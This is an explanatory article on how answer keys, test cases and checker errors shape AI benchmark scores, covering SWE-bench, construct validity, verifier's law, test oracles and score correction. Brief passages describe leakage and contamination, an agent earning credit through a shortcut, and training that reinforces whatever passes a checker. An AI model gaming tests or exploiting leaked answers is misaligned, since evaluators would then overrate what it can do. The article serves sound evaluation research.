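# How reference answers and test cases affect the validity of AI evaluations

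## What are reference answers and test cases, and what is a score based on them supposed to show?

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out what an AI system can do. Evaluators give the system a task, the system produces a submission (a number, an essay, a program), and a checker gives the submission a verdict, usually pass or fail. The score is the share of tasks the system passes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers, customers and governments use the score to support claims about the system, for instance that it can reason about mathematics or repair software.

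The checker can be a few lines of code that compare two pieces of text, a set of tests that run a submitted program, or a model grader, which is a language model that judges submissions. Most checkers rely on work that people did before the first submission arrived, so judging a submission can take little effort even when grading the task from scratch would be slow or difficult.

For questions with a short answer, evaluators write a reference answer in advance, and the checker compares each submission with it. A collection of reference answers is an answer key. Suppose a school word problem says that a baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls, and asks how many remain. The evaluators work out the answer, 26, once and store it. A program can then mark any number of submissions, but it can mark some of them wrongly. A strict program that accepts only the digits will fail "twenty-six".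 This is a false rejection, in which the checker fails a correct submission. A lax program that looks for "26" anywhere in the text will pass "126". This is a false acceptance, in which the checker passes a wrong submission. A model grader, with or without the reference answer, would probably avoid both errors, though it makes mistakes of its own.

Two correct programs can have almost no lines in common, so evaluators usually check code with test cases instead of reference answers. A test case pairs an input or situation with the behaviour a correct program must show, and a unit test is a test case written as code. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years, and the test cases are 2024 (yes) and 2023 (no). A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four passes both, but it wrongly returns yes for 1900. A third test case, 1900 (no), would catch the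 mistake.

It would catch nothing if the system knew the three years in advance and returned three stored answers. Evaluators therefore score systems on hidden tests, which the systems are not shown. Leakage happens when the answers or tests reach the system anyway, either through training data, which is called contamination, or during the run. Scores can also rise without leakage. If developers keep adjusting a system until more of its submissions pass, they may overfit it to the checker, meaning that it gets better at producing what the checker accepts without improving as much at the task.

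### A SWE-bench item, from bug report to verdict

Real test suites are messier than the leap-year example. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, one of the best-known benchmarks for code, from the records of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user files an issue, which is a bug report or a request. A contributor replies with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. The team gathered about 93,000 pull requests and kept the 11,407 merged ones that resolved an issue and edited the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each contributor's change and discarded every candidate that would not install or run, or in which no test switched from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

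Contributors wrote these tests to guard their own fixes, without AI systems in mind. The benchmark uses the tests to judge someone else's fixes.

Item 14365 is an example from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy that can read data files in a format called QDP. A user reported that Astropy crashed on a file containing "read serr 1 2" because it expected commands to be in capitals, although the QDP program itself accepts both capitals and small letters. The system under evaluation receives the text of this issue and the repository (the project's complete code) as it stood before the fix. It must return a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

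The evaluators hold back everything else. They have the reference solution, the human-written change that the task came from, often called the gold patch. For this item it alters two lines. One alteration makes Astropy ignore case when it recognises a line of the file, and the other does the same for "NO", the marker for a missing value, which the issue never mentions. They also have two groups of tests:

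- One fail-to-pass test, which fails on the old code and passes once the gold patch is in place.
- Eight pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the fix and must go on passing.

To score a submission, a program restores the old code, installs it, adds the contributor's test changes, applies the submitted patch and runs the tests. The item counts as resolved only if all nine pass, with no partial credit. A test missing from the log counts as a failure, and a patch that still cannot be applied after an automatic repair scores zero. The program never compares the submitted patch with the gold patch, so a system can solve the problem in any way that passes the tests.

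Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, found the right pattern in the Astropy code but rewrote its capitals as small letters, so the code accepted only lowercase instead of only uppercase. The patch failed the new test and also broke tests that the old code had passed, which is the kind of damage the pass-to-pass tests are meant to detect. Jimenez and colleagues report that the median item has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so for a typical item, a single test determines whether the bug is judged to be fixed.

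The benchmark's score is the percentage of items resolved. The best model in the original paper resolved 1.96%. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the items and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The best result on that subset had reached 80.9% by February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting the score, citing an audit that had found faulty tests and contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

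### Validity belongs to the claim

The intended capability is the ability that an evaluation's score is meant to measure. For SWE-bench, it is something like real-world software engineering. Nobody can observe such an ability directly, a problem psychologists have long faced with intelligence and anxiety.

The classic paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses the word "construct" for an attribute that the tester postulates and assumes to show up in test performance. In one example, a test score correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Reporting that correlation requires no interpretation, but claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety does, because the same correlation would appear if the test measured academic ambition. Deciding between the two interpretations takes further evidence.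 Scores that also rise with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and show no relation to social class or career aims, would favor anxiety over ambition.

Samuel Messick, of the American testing organisation ETS, built this into a general account in 1989 and restated it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He defined validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. He wrote that it is "not a property of the test or assessment as such". We therefore can't judge whether SWE-bench is valid until somebody says what its score is supposed to mean.

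The same answer key and scores can support a narrow claim better than a broad one. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems much like the one about the baker, is an example. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about using the same results to make claims about logical reasoning.

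Messick thinks two threats to validity operate in every assessment. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified has this problem if its scores are used to make claims about software engineering in general. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that, of the benchmark's items, 87% are bug fixes, around 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and nearly half come from the web framework Django. Engineers also design systems and build new features. A high score is therefore decent evidence that a model can make small repairs in well-known Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can do the rest of the job.

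The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something besides the ability raises or lowers the score. Difficult prose in a test of subject knowledge lowers poor readers' scores, while a comprehension passage that some candidates already know raises their scores. SWE-bench has had both problems. Models in 2023 struggled with the patch format itself, and Claude 2 produced a patch that could be applied for only 43% of items in the main experiment, so some of its failures must reflect trouble with formatting more than trouble with the bug. Contamination has raised scores, as a familiar passage does.

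Messick concedes that what counts as irrelevant is often open to dispute. One item in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug report by Grosse, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, about Django accepting usernames that end in a line break. Grosse explains the cause and supplies a corrected pattern that is almost the same as the gold patch. Some researchers call such hints a "solution leak". Brand and Denain disagree, arguing that real bug reports often propose a fix. Both positions are reasonable, depending on what the score is supposed to show. The hint is part of the job if the claim is that a system can handle bug reports as maintainers receive them, but it makes the item too easy if the claim is that the system can work out repairs unaided.

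Benchmark developers could settle many such disputes by saying exactly what they mean to measure and why their tasks measure it, but they often do not. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Exact match as at least part of the scoring | 81.3% |
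| Exact match as the only scoring method | 40.7% |
| A model grader for at least part of the scoring | 17.1% |
| A definition of the ability under test | 78.2% |
| Some evidence for the validity of the benchmark | 53.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions that authors gave, 47.8% concerned abilities whose meaning is contested, such as harmlessness. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. The figure of 53.4% is, if anything, too high, because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A review of conference papers can also miss benchmarks that companies publish themselves. A benchmark that lacks a justification is not necessarily misleading,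 but readers have to work out for themselves what justifies the score.

### From a pass to a claim about ability

That case has a structure. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed treating the interpretation of a test score as an argument, with inferences and assumptions that one can write down and examine for plausibility. When a checker with prepared answers or tests has passed a submission, the argument has four links. For the Astropy item they run as follows:

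1. The checker returned a pass. All nine tests succeeded.
2. The submission is correct. Astropy now reads QDP files whatever the case of their commands, and nothing else has broken.
3. The system reached it by the intended ability. It traced the fault and worked out a repair, without recalling or looking up the published one.
4. The ability carries over to real work. The system would do about as well on a bug in a company's private code, where the maintainers have to live with the patch.

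Only the pass is something the evaluators observe. They infer the rest, and each step needs evidence of its own.

Passing many tests does not guarantee that a solution is correct. In one SWE-bench item, Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, crashed on certain text encodings. SWE-Llama 13b, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained, changed one line and passed all 81 tests. The team still called the result "lucky". The reference solution, or gold patch, used the project's own conversion function, which covers cases the issue did not describe, and the team doubted that the model's simpler fix would handle future problems.

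An agent can also submit a correct answer without using the ability the task was meant to test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a task that called for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The AI agent submitted a published network already known to be optimal, and the record of its work contained no search for one. The network was correct, so the checker was right to award full marks, but those marks are very weak evidence that the agent can discover algorithms.

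Shao and colleagues conclude from such cases that a score supports a claim about a capability only when success on the evaluation requires that capability. This condition is severe if taken literally, because few tasks can exclude every shortcut. In their own audit, they apply a milder standard and treat a score as misleading only if the agent used the shortcut and received credit for the result. An exposed answer file that the agent never opened therefore does not count against the run.

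The inference from a score to performance on real work can fail even when every earlier inference holds. Brand and Denain point out that the reviewers who produced SWE-bench Verified selected clearly written issues with well-defined solutions, while most engineers mostly work on vaguer requests. A system might fix every bug in the set correctly and without cheating, yet do poorly when a colleague's request leaves out much of the necessary information.

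A fail is likewise taken to show that the submission was wrong and that the system therefore lacks the ability. These inferences are no safer than those drawn from a pass, because the checker may have rejected good work or the system may have failed only because of the required format.

Improving one part of an evaluation does little for the others. Even flawless tests would pass a bug fix that the system had memorised, and a task that no system has seen can still have a test that accepts broken code.

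## How does preparing an answer or tests make a hard task easy to check?

Some tasks take much less work to check than to do. Someone solving a sudoku has to try many candidates, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that no digit repeats in a row, column or box. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) calls this gap the asymmetry of verification and points out that people can widen it by doing some of the work in advance.

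Wei gives three examples. A competition mathematics problem is trivial to mark with an answer key. Checking a program by reading it is tedious, so LeetCode, a website for practising programming problems, runs each submission on stored test cases. Wei thinks this works if the tests cover the problem well. Preparation helps less with "Name a Dutch soccer player". A list of famous players lets a grader check many answers immediately, but an obscure goalkeeper from the 1950s would also be correct, and somebody would have to look him up.

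### What a key costs and saves

Suppose an expert needs 5 hours to check one submission to a hard problem from scratch. Preparing a reference answer (a key) takes 10 hours, because the expert has to solve the problem and then check the solution. With the key, checking a submission takes 1 minute.

| Submissions | Total time without a key | Total time with a key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 10 hours 1 minute |
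| 2 | 10 hours | 10 hours 2 minutes |
| 3 | 15 hours | 10 hours 3 minutes |
| 100 | 500 hours | 11 hours 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 5,000 hours | 26 hours 40 minutes |

If a key takes K hours to make, and checking each submission takes v hours without it and c hours with it, the key saves time once the number of submissions exceeds K / (v − c). Here that is 10 / (5 − 1/60), or just over 2, so the key saves time from the third submission.

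Each task needs its own key, so the time saved depends on how many submissions each task gets. A benchmark of 500 such problems would take 5,000 hours to prepare. If 20 systems then attempted it, checking their 10,000 submissions would add about 167 hours, compared with 50,000 hours without keys. A company that wants one answer to one question would spend 10 hours on a key to save 5 hours of checking, and preparing the key would already give it the answer.

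Reusing an answer key also repeats any mistake in it. If the key is wrong, every submission with the right answer fails and every submission with the key's wrong answer passes. An expert who checks 1,000 submissions from scratch will also make some errors, but they will probably be scattered.

### Verifier's law

Cheap checking is useful for training as well as for evaluation. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to high rewards. A checker can supply those rewards. Wei therefore proposes "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By verifiable he means that a task has five properties:

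1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A checker can judge a solution within seconds.
3. It can judge many solutions at the same time.
4. Its verdicts follow the real quality of the solutions closely.
5. It can rank different solutions to the same problem.

An answer key or a set of tests makes checking fast and scalable. It cannot make people agree on what is good, and the verdicts are only as accurate as the key or tests. A pass or fail result also does not rank solutions, although Wei notes that averaging over many problems produces a graded score.

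As evidence, Wei says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most benchmarks so far. This support is weaker than it sounds because, as he says himself, benchmarks without those properties struggle to become popular, so there are few to compare the solved ones with. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* contains a forecast that fits the law better. It predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will succeed half the time on software tasks that take people years or decades, if the results are easy and cheap to check. But the forecast covers only tasks that also need few new ideas.

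If the law holds even roughly, the properties that make a task convenient for a benchmark also make it convenient for training. Benchmark scores would then tend to be higher than performance on work that nobody can check easily, even if every answer key were correct.

### Where the answers come from

The most direct way to get an answer key is to solve the task first. This limits the benchmark to problems that its makers can solve, and any mistake in their solution becomes part of the key. A second person who solves the problem independently will catch many mistakes, but not a misunderstanding that both people share.

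Question writers can escape the limit by starting from the answer. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how people built BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions for AI agents that search the web. The writer picked a person, place or thing, chose several facts that together should identify it, and asked what fit them all. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father spent more than three decades in law enforcement. Someone answering the question might have to go through hundreds of casts, but the writer knew the series from the start.

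The question writer does not know whether a second series also fits. Ruling that out would take the search that the method avoids, and if another series does fit, the checker will mark a correct answer wrong. BrowseComp's difficulty test does not guard against this. Its question writers confirmed that another person could not answer within ten minutes and that existing models failed. But a model that answers correctly also appears to fail when the key is wrong, so the test would keep faulty questions along with hard ones.

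For some tasks, a program can compute the answer key. Wei cites adding two 900-digit numbers as a task where checking takes as much work as solving, but a computer can produce and store the sum instantly. The risk is that the code won't match the question. For example, if a question asks how many days a hotel guest stayed and the program counts nights, the key will be wrong.

SWE-bench takes its tasks from project history, which supplies real tasks with little extra effort because contributors have already done the work. But the history records only one accepted fix for each task and the tests that came with it. A test for a detail that the bug report left out, such as Astropy's handling of "NO", can fail a patch that fixes everything the report describes. The tests also miss errors in behaviour that the contributor didn't test. The answers are public too, so models may have been trained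 on them.

### One answer, many answers, and every possible input

An answer key works best when there is one correct answer, as with the baker's 26 rolls. The checker then only has to recognise that answer in different forms.

When many answers are correct, a list of some of them leads evaluators to reject the others. Evaluators can do better by storing the conditions that a correct answer must meet. Wei's example is fitting 11 hexagons of equal size into the smallest possible outer hexagon, a problem on which Google used its AlphaEvolve system. A program can confirm that the pieces fit without overlapping and measure the outer hexagon. This is enough to show that a solution beats the record, but not that no smaller outer hexagon is possible.

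Code is even harder to check, because a correct program has to work on every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, so tests can only cover a sample.

A faulty program can pass many tests. The leap-year function from earlier is wrong for only three years in every 400. If evaluators test it on 100 years picked at random, the chance that it passes every test is 0.9925 to the power of 100, or about 47%. A tester who knows the rule can expose the error with one test, the year 1900. A few well-chosen tests can therefore catch mistakes that many random tests would miss, but only mistakes that somebody thought to look for.

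A proof about a program can cover every input. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of Lean, a proof assistant, which checks a formal proof step by step. But the proof guarantees only the property that somebody wrote down, so people still have to state correctly what the program should do.

### The test oracle problem

Software engineers faced this difficulty decades before anyone evaluated language models. They use the term "test oracle", which William Howden introduced in 1978, for a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that people often write a program because they do not know the answer, so they have nothing to compare its output with.

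Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, note that researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically. None of that progress supplies the correct output for each input. A tool can produce a million dates for the leap-year function in a moment, but somebody or something still has to provide a million right answers. The survey covers 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorts them by how they deal with this:

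- Specified oracles (317 publications) compare a program's behaviour with a formal description of what it should do.
- Derived oracles (245) rely on something that already exists, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program.
- Implicit oracles (76) look for obvious faults, such as crashes.
- The other 56 publications deal with cases that have no automatic oracle, where a person usually has to judge.

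The pass-to-pass tests in SWE-bench work like a derived oracle, because they treat the project's earlier behaviour as correct. They would therefore fail a patch that fixed faulty behaviour the contributor had left unchanged.

Testers who don't know the right output can sometimes check how several outputs relate to each other, a technique called metamorphic testing. For example, if every road is two-way, a route planner should find the same shortest distance from A to B as from B to A, though a planner that is wrong by the same amount in both directions would also pass this test.

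Barr and colleagues also define what would make an oracle fully reliable. An oracle is sound if it never accepts incorrect behaviour, and complete if it never rejects correct behaviour. In general, no oracle can be both. Neither property alone makes an oracle useful, because an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

These definitions apply to the behaviour that a tester observes. Even if an oracle judges every run correctly, the program could still fail on an input that nobody tried. Evaluators who rely on tests therefore need both correct expected outputs and well-chosen inputs.

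### Is checking easier in general?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people generalize too far from examples like sudoku, where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Their intuition often comes from P versus NP, an open question in computer science. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. Wentworth points out that this belief is only about problems that are easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is easier than solving in general.

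His counterexample concerns whether a program halts or runs forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since it can print one word and stop. But no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will halt.

One commenter replied that this matters little in practice and compared it to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.000001 inches would be very hard to judge, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who receives a baffling program can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. Evaluators can do the same, but a checker that rejects whatever it cannot follow will reject some correct work, which is fair only if the instructions ask for clarity.

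Another participant answered that the real difficulty comes from adversaries, who look for submissions that will fool both the checker and the person behind it. They argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. The first commenter countered that specific faults are usually easy to confirm once someone points them out. For example, someone who claims that a program has a security hole can prove it by breaking in. A further objection was that fixing faults one at a time never shows that none are left.

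Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different claims. One example can show that a program has a fault, but showing that it has none requires accounting for every input. Failing a correct test is therefore strong evidence that the code is wrong, while passing is much weaker evidence that it is right. The point about adversaries applies even when a system has no intention to deceive, because training against a checker reinforces whatever passes.

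Other commenters gave examples in which the checker receives extra information. No general method can determine whether a program computes a given function, but checking a proof that it does is routine. One commenter gave the example of a semiprime, a number that is the product of two primes. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but a person who sees only the result would have to factor it to confirm that it is a semiprime. Checking becomes easy if the maker reveals the two primes. They serve as an answer key, recording information that was obvious when the maker set the task but is very hard to recover later. BrowseComp's question writers also create an answer key when they record the name of the series they started from.

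A more technical reply was that checking an answer to a yes-or-no problem can never be harder than solving the problem, because the checker can ignore the submission and solve the problem again. This does not apply to tasks with many good answers. For example, a checker who writes a second essay still does not know whether the first is good.

Wei claims that preparation can often make checking easier, but not that checking is always easier than doing the task. He notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can invent a diet in seconds, while finding out whether it is healthy would take years. His claim is compatible with Wentworth's argument.

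### Which hard-to-check tasks can a key help with?

People call tasks hard to verify for several different reasons. *LLM’s Verification Problem* sets aside subjective tasks, such as judging a poem, and divides the rest into those that are cheaper to check than to solve and those where checking costs about as much. *Benchmarking Real Work* uses the word "fuzzy" for tasks that are hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because nobody can easily tell whether the system has reached it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, adds tasks that are unsafe to verify. Together with the cases above, this gives six kinds of difficulty:

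| Why checking is hard | Example | Can a key or tests help? |
|---|---|---|
| It takes as much work as solving | Finding one figure in a badly scanned PDF | Yes |
| Many answers are acceptable | Translating a paragraph | Partly |
| Correctness covers every input | Writing secure software | Partly |
| The result takes years to appear | Designing a healthy diet | Only where the outcome is already known |
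| People disagree about what is good | Writing a poem | No |
| The direct check is dangerous | Making a superintelligent AI safe | No |

Suppose a company wants an AI system to extract one number from each of a million PDFs. To check any result, a person would have to open the file and find the number. Some developers ask a second model to check the first, but *LLM’s Verification Problem* calls this circular because the second model faces nearly the same task. An answer key made by hand provides independent information. If people extract the numbers from 500 randomly chosen files and the system gets 96% of them right, the company can expect roughly 40,000 errors in the full set. The key makes the system's accuracy easy to estimate, but it doesn't show which of the other results are wrong, so checking them takes as much work as before.

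A prepared list of requirements can make even research easier to check. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a researcher asked 12 models to reproduce a 2018 experiment in which two programs debate what digit an image shows. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Some later failures were easy to overlook unless the checker knew what to look for, such as a missing minus sign that made the program arguing for the false digit help its opponent.

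The researcher concludes that a task can look unverifiable partly because the attempts are so bad that a checker has nothing to grade. This conclusion comes from one task that had already been published, so the researcher knew what a correct result looked like. Nobody can write such a complete list of checks in advance for a new research question.

When an outcome won't be known for years, evaluators can use past cases instead. A forecast of last year's election is easy to grade, but the result may have been in the system's training data. When people disagree about what makes an answer good, an answer key only records somebody's preference, and the score measures agreement with that person.

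*Benchmarking Real Work* argues that existing evaluations contain too few fuzzy tasks and that long software projects contain more. Fuzzy tasks are the hardest to make a key for, which gives evaluators an understandable reason to leave them out. Omitting them produces the construct underrepresentation that Messick described, and better keys for the remaining tasks will not fix it.

Evaluators could not prepare an answer key for tasks that are unsafe to verify, even with unlimited time and money. A drug developer can learn most by giving a drug to patients, but a dangerous drug may kill them. Petri dish experiments are safer but less informative. The equivalent direct test for a superintelligent AI would be to release it and see whether a catastrophe follows. Evaluators could prepare answers for safer, indirect tests, but they would have no safe way to find out whether passing those tests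 predicts what happens after release.

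## How do a checker's mistakes change the score?

Checkers that rely on answer keys or tests get some verdicts wrong. Accepting a wrong answer raises the score, and rejecting a correct one lowers it. These errors can cancel out for one system but not for a better one, so a checker that makes many mistakes may score the first system accurately and the better one far too low.

### From true ability to score

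Let p be the share of tasks that a system really solves. Let r be the false rejection rate, the share of correct submissions that the checker fails, and let a be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong submissions that it passes. Correct submissions make up p of the total, and 1 − r of them pass. Wrong submissions make up the remaining 1 − p, and a of them pass. Adding these together gives the observed pass rate, q:

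q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a checker fails 10% of correct submissions and passes 15% of wrong ones, and the benchmark has 1,000 tasks.

| Tasks really solved | Correct submissions that pass | Wrong submissions that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 150 | 15% |
| 600 | 540 | 60 | 60% |
| 800 | 720 | 30 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 90% |

The system that solves 600 tasks gets exactly the right score, even though 120 of its verdicts are wrong, because the 60 correct submissions that fail are offset by the 60 wrong ones that pass. The system that solves 800 tasks loses credit for 80 correct submissions and gains credit for only 30 wrong ones, so its measured lead is 15 points instead of the true 20. A perfect system would score 90%.

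The errors cancel when p equals a / (a + r), which is 60% here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same algebra to model graders. In its example, where a is 0.30 and r is 0.10, the errors cancel at 75%. Scores are too high when p is below the canceling point and too low when p is above it. The same checker can therefore overstate the scores of the weak systems that first attempt a benchmark and understate the scores of the strong ones that come later.

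If the checker has the same error rates for two systems, the expected gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − r − a, or 0.75 in the table. The systems look more alike than they are, but the better one still tends to score higher as long as r and a add up to less than 1.

### Working back from the score

Anyone who knows the error rates can rearrange the formula to recover p:

p = (q − a) / (1 − r − a)

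A score of 75% gives a corrected score of (0.75 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 80%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants in a health study, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The test detects about 94% of infections and clears about 97% of people who aren't infected. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, which implies that more than half of the positive results were false.

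The formula is undefined when r + a = 1, because it would divide by zero. A checker with these error rates passes correct and wrong work equally often, so the score contains no information about the system. A result below 0% or above 100% suggests that the error rates do not fit the data. For example, with the rates in the table, a score of 95% would mean that the system solves 107% of the tasks.

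The correction also makes the estimate less precise. A score of 75% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 4 points. If evaluators estimated r and a by checking 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions by hand, the corrected score would be 80%, give or take 8 points. In the HIV example, the standard error is 3.7 points, larger than the estimate, mainly because researchers measured the false positive rate on only 32 uninfected people.

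Evaluators who have to grade a sample by hand could instead report the result for that sample alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches using Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. None of the seven model graders they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than the same number of human votes alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, a model grader was accurate enough.

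### Error rates that do not carry over

The correction works only if the error rates measured on one set of submissions also hold for the set being scored. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects three results for PATCH-SIM, which filters bug fixes by comparing how the code runs before and after each fix. PATCH-SIM rejected none of 29 correct machine-generated fixes, 16 of 194 fixes by developers, and 3 of 10 correct fixes in a later study. An evaluator could therefore set r, the share of correct submissions rejected, at 0, 0.08 or 0.30, depending on which result they used.

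The corrected score can vary greatly with the data used to estimate the checker's error rates. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) uses two model judges to estimate what share of images in ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition benchmark, have wrong labels. For the part of the benchmark that does not come from the original ImageNet collection, the estimate after correcting for the judges' errors ranges from 42% to 87%, depending on which of four image sets the error rates come from.

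Error rates can also vary with difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a checker accepts 5% of wrong submissions on the easy tasks but 25% on the hard ones. Its average false acceptance rate is 15%, and r is still 10%. A system that solves 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones solves 60% overall. It scores 63%, because most of its wrong submissions are on hard tasks, where the checker accepts a larger share of them. Correcting with the average rate gives 64%, which is further from the true 60% than the raw score is.

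Iyengar (2026) found in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the accuracy of model graders depends on task difficulty, and that using one average rate for all tasks biases forecasts. Iyengar also found, on three sets of programming problems, that tests pass a larger share of a model's wrong programs when the model is more capable. One possible reason is that better models make subtler mistakes.

This can be true even though *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that programs that pass basic tests are more likely to be wrong when a weaker model wrote them. Suppose a strong model solves 80 of 100 problems and the tests pass 30% of its wrong programs, while a weak model solves 40 and the tests pass 15% of its wrong programs. If r is 10% for both, the tests accept 72 correct and 6 wrong programs from the strong model, so about 8% of its accepted programs are wrong. They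 accept 36 correct and 9 wrong programs from the weak model, which is 20% wrong.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

On some tasks, the checker rejects every correct submission, for example because the answer key is wrong. If this happens on 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks and the checker is otherwise perfect, a system that solves every task correctly scores 90%. A higher score means that the system gave some of the wrong answers in the key, which can be a sign of leakage.

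A random false rejection rate of 10% produces the same ceiling, but random errors partly average out over repeated runs, while errors from flawed tasks do not. The effect of flawed tasks also depends on which tasks a system can solve. Suppose all 50 flawed tasks are among the 200 hardest. A system that solves only the other 300 correctly scores 60%, while a perfect system gets no credit for the 50 flawed tasks and scores 90%. Correcting both scores with r at 0.10 would correctly raise the perfect system's score to 100% but wrongly raise the weaker system's to 67%.

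Flawed tasks make up a larger share of failures as systems improve. In this example, they account for a quarter of the weaker system's failures and all of the perfect system's. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports a similar pattern for 103 vision models on ImageNet-Hard. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the recorded errors were on images that the audit flagged as mislabelled.

Repairing the tasks can raise scores a great deal. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six physics benchmarks. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter problems, they repaired 29 questions or answers and removed one problem. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader.

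The same model's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but this comparison is weaker evidence. The corrected score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions. If evaluators did nothing except remove 86 questions that the model had failed, its score would rise to about 82% without any new correct answers. Removing flawed questions is reasonable, but the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs, so they could find correct answers that the grader had rejected but not wrong answers that it had accepted.

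### How the worse system can come out ahead

A checker can reverse the ranking of two systems if its error rates differ between them. Suppose system A solves 80% of tasks and system B solves 75%, and the checker passes 15% of wrong submissions from either. If it also fails 15% of A's correct submissions because of their formatting, but only 5% of B's, then A scores 71% and B scores 75%.

Differences this large do occur. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, examined an archive of test results for bug fixes that language models had written for Java programs. Some of the fixes were exact copies of the developer's own, so they should have passed. On the same 51 bugs, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Nafis re-ran failed copies from the whole archive, and 68 of the 71 that produced a clear result passed.

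A checker's mistakes can reverse the ranking of two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions, and a larger model judged their reasoning without seeing their final answers or the answer key. Gemma answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%. But the judge rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct responses and only about 1% of Qwen's, which put Qwen ahead, with a score of 82.6% to Gemma's 69.9%.

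Fiedler then tried to correct the scores. Applying Qwen's error rates to both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit from 12.7 points to 33.0, because the correction divides the gap by 1 − r − a, which was only about 0.38. Using separate rates for each model gave an interval that ran from Gemma being 63 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, which relies more on the hand-labelled sample when the judge is poor, put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. Judging without a key is unusually hard, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

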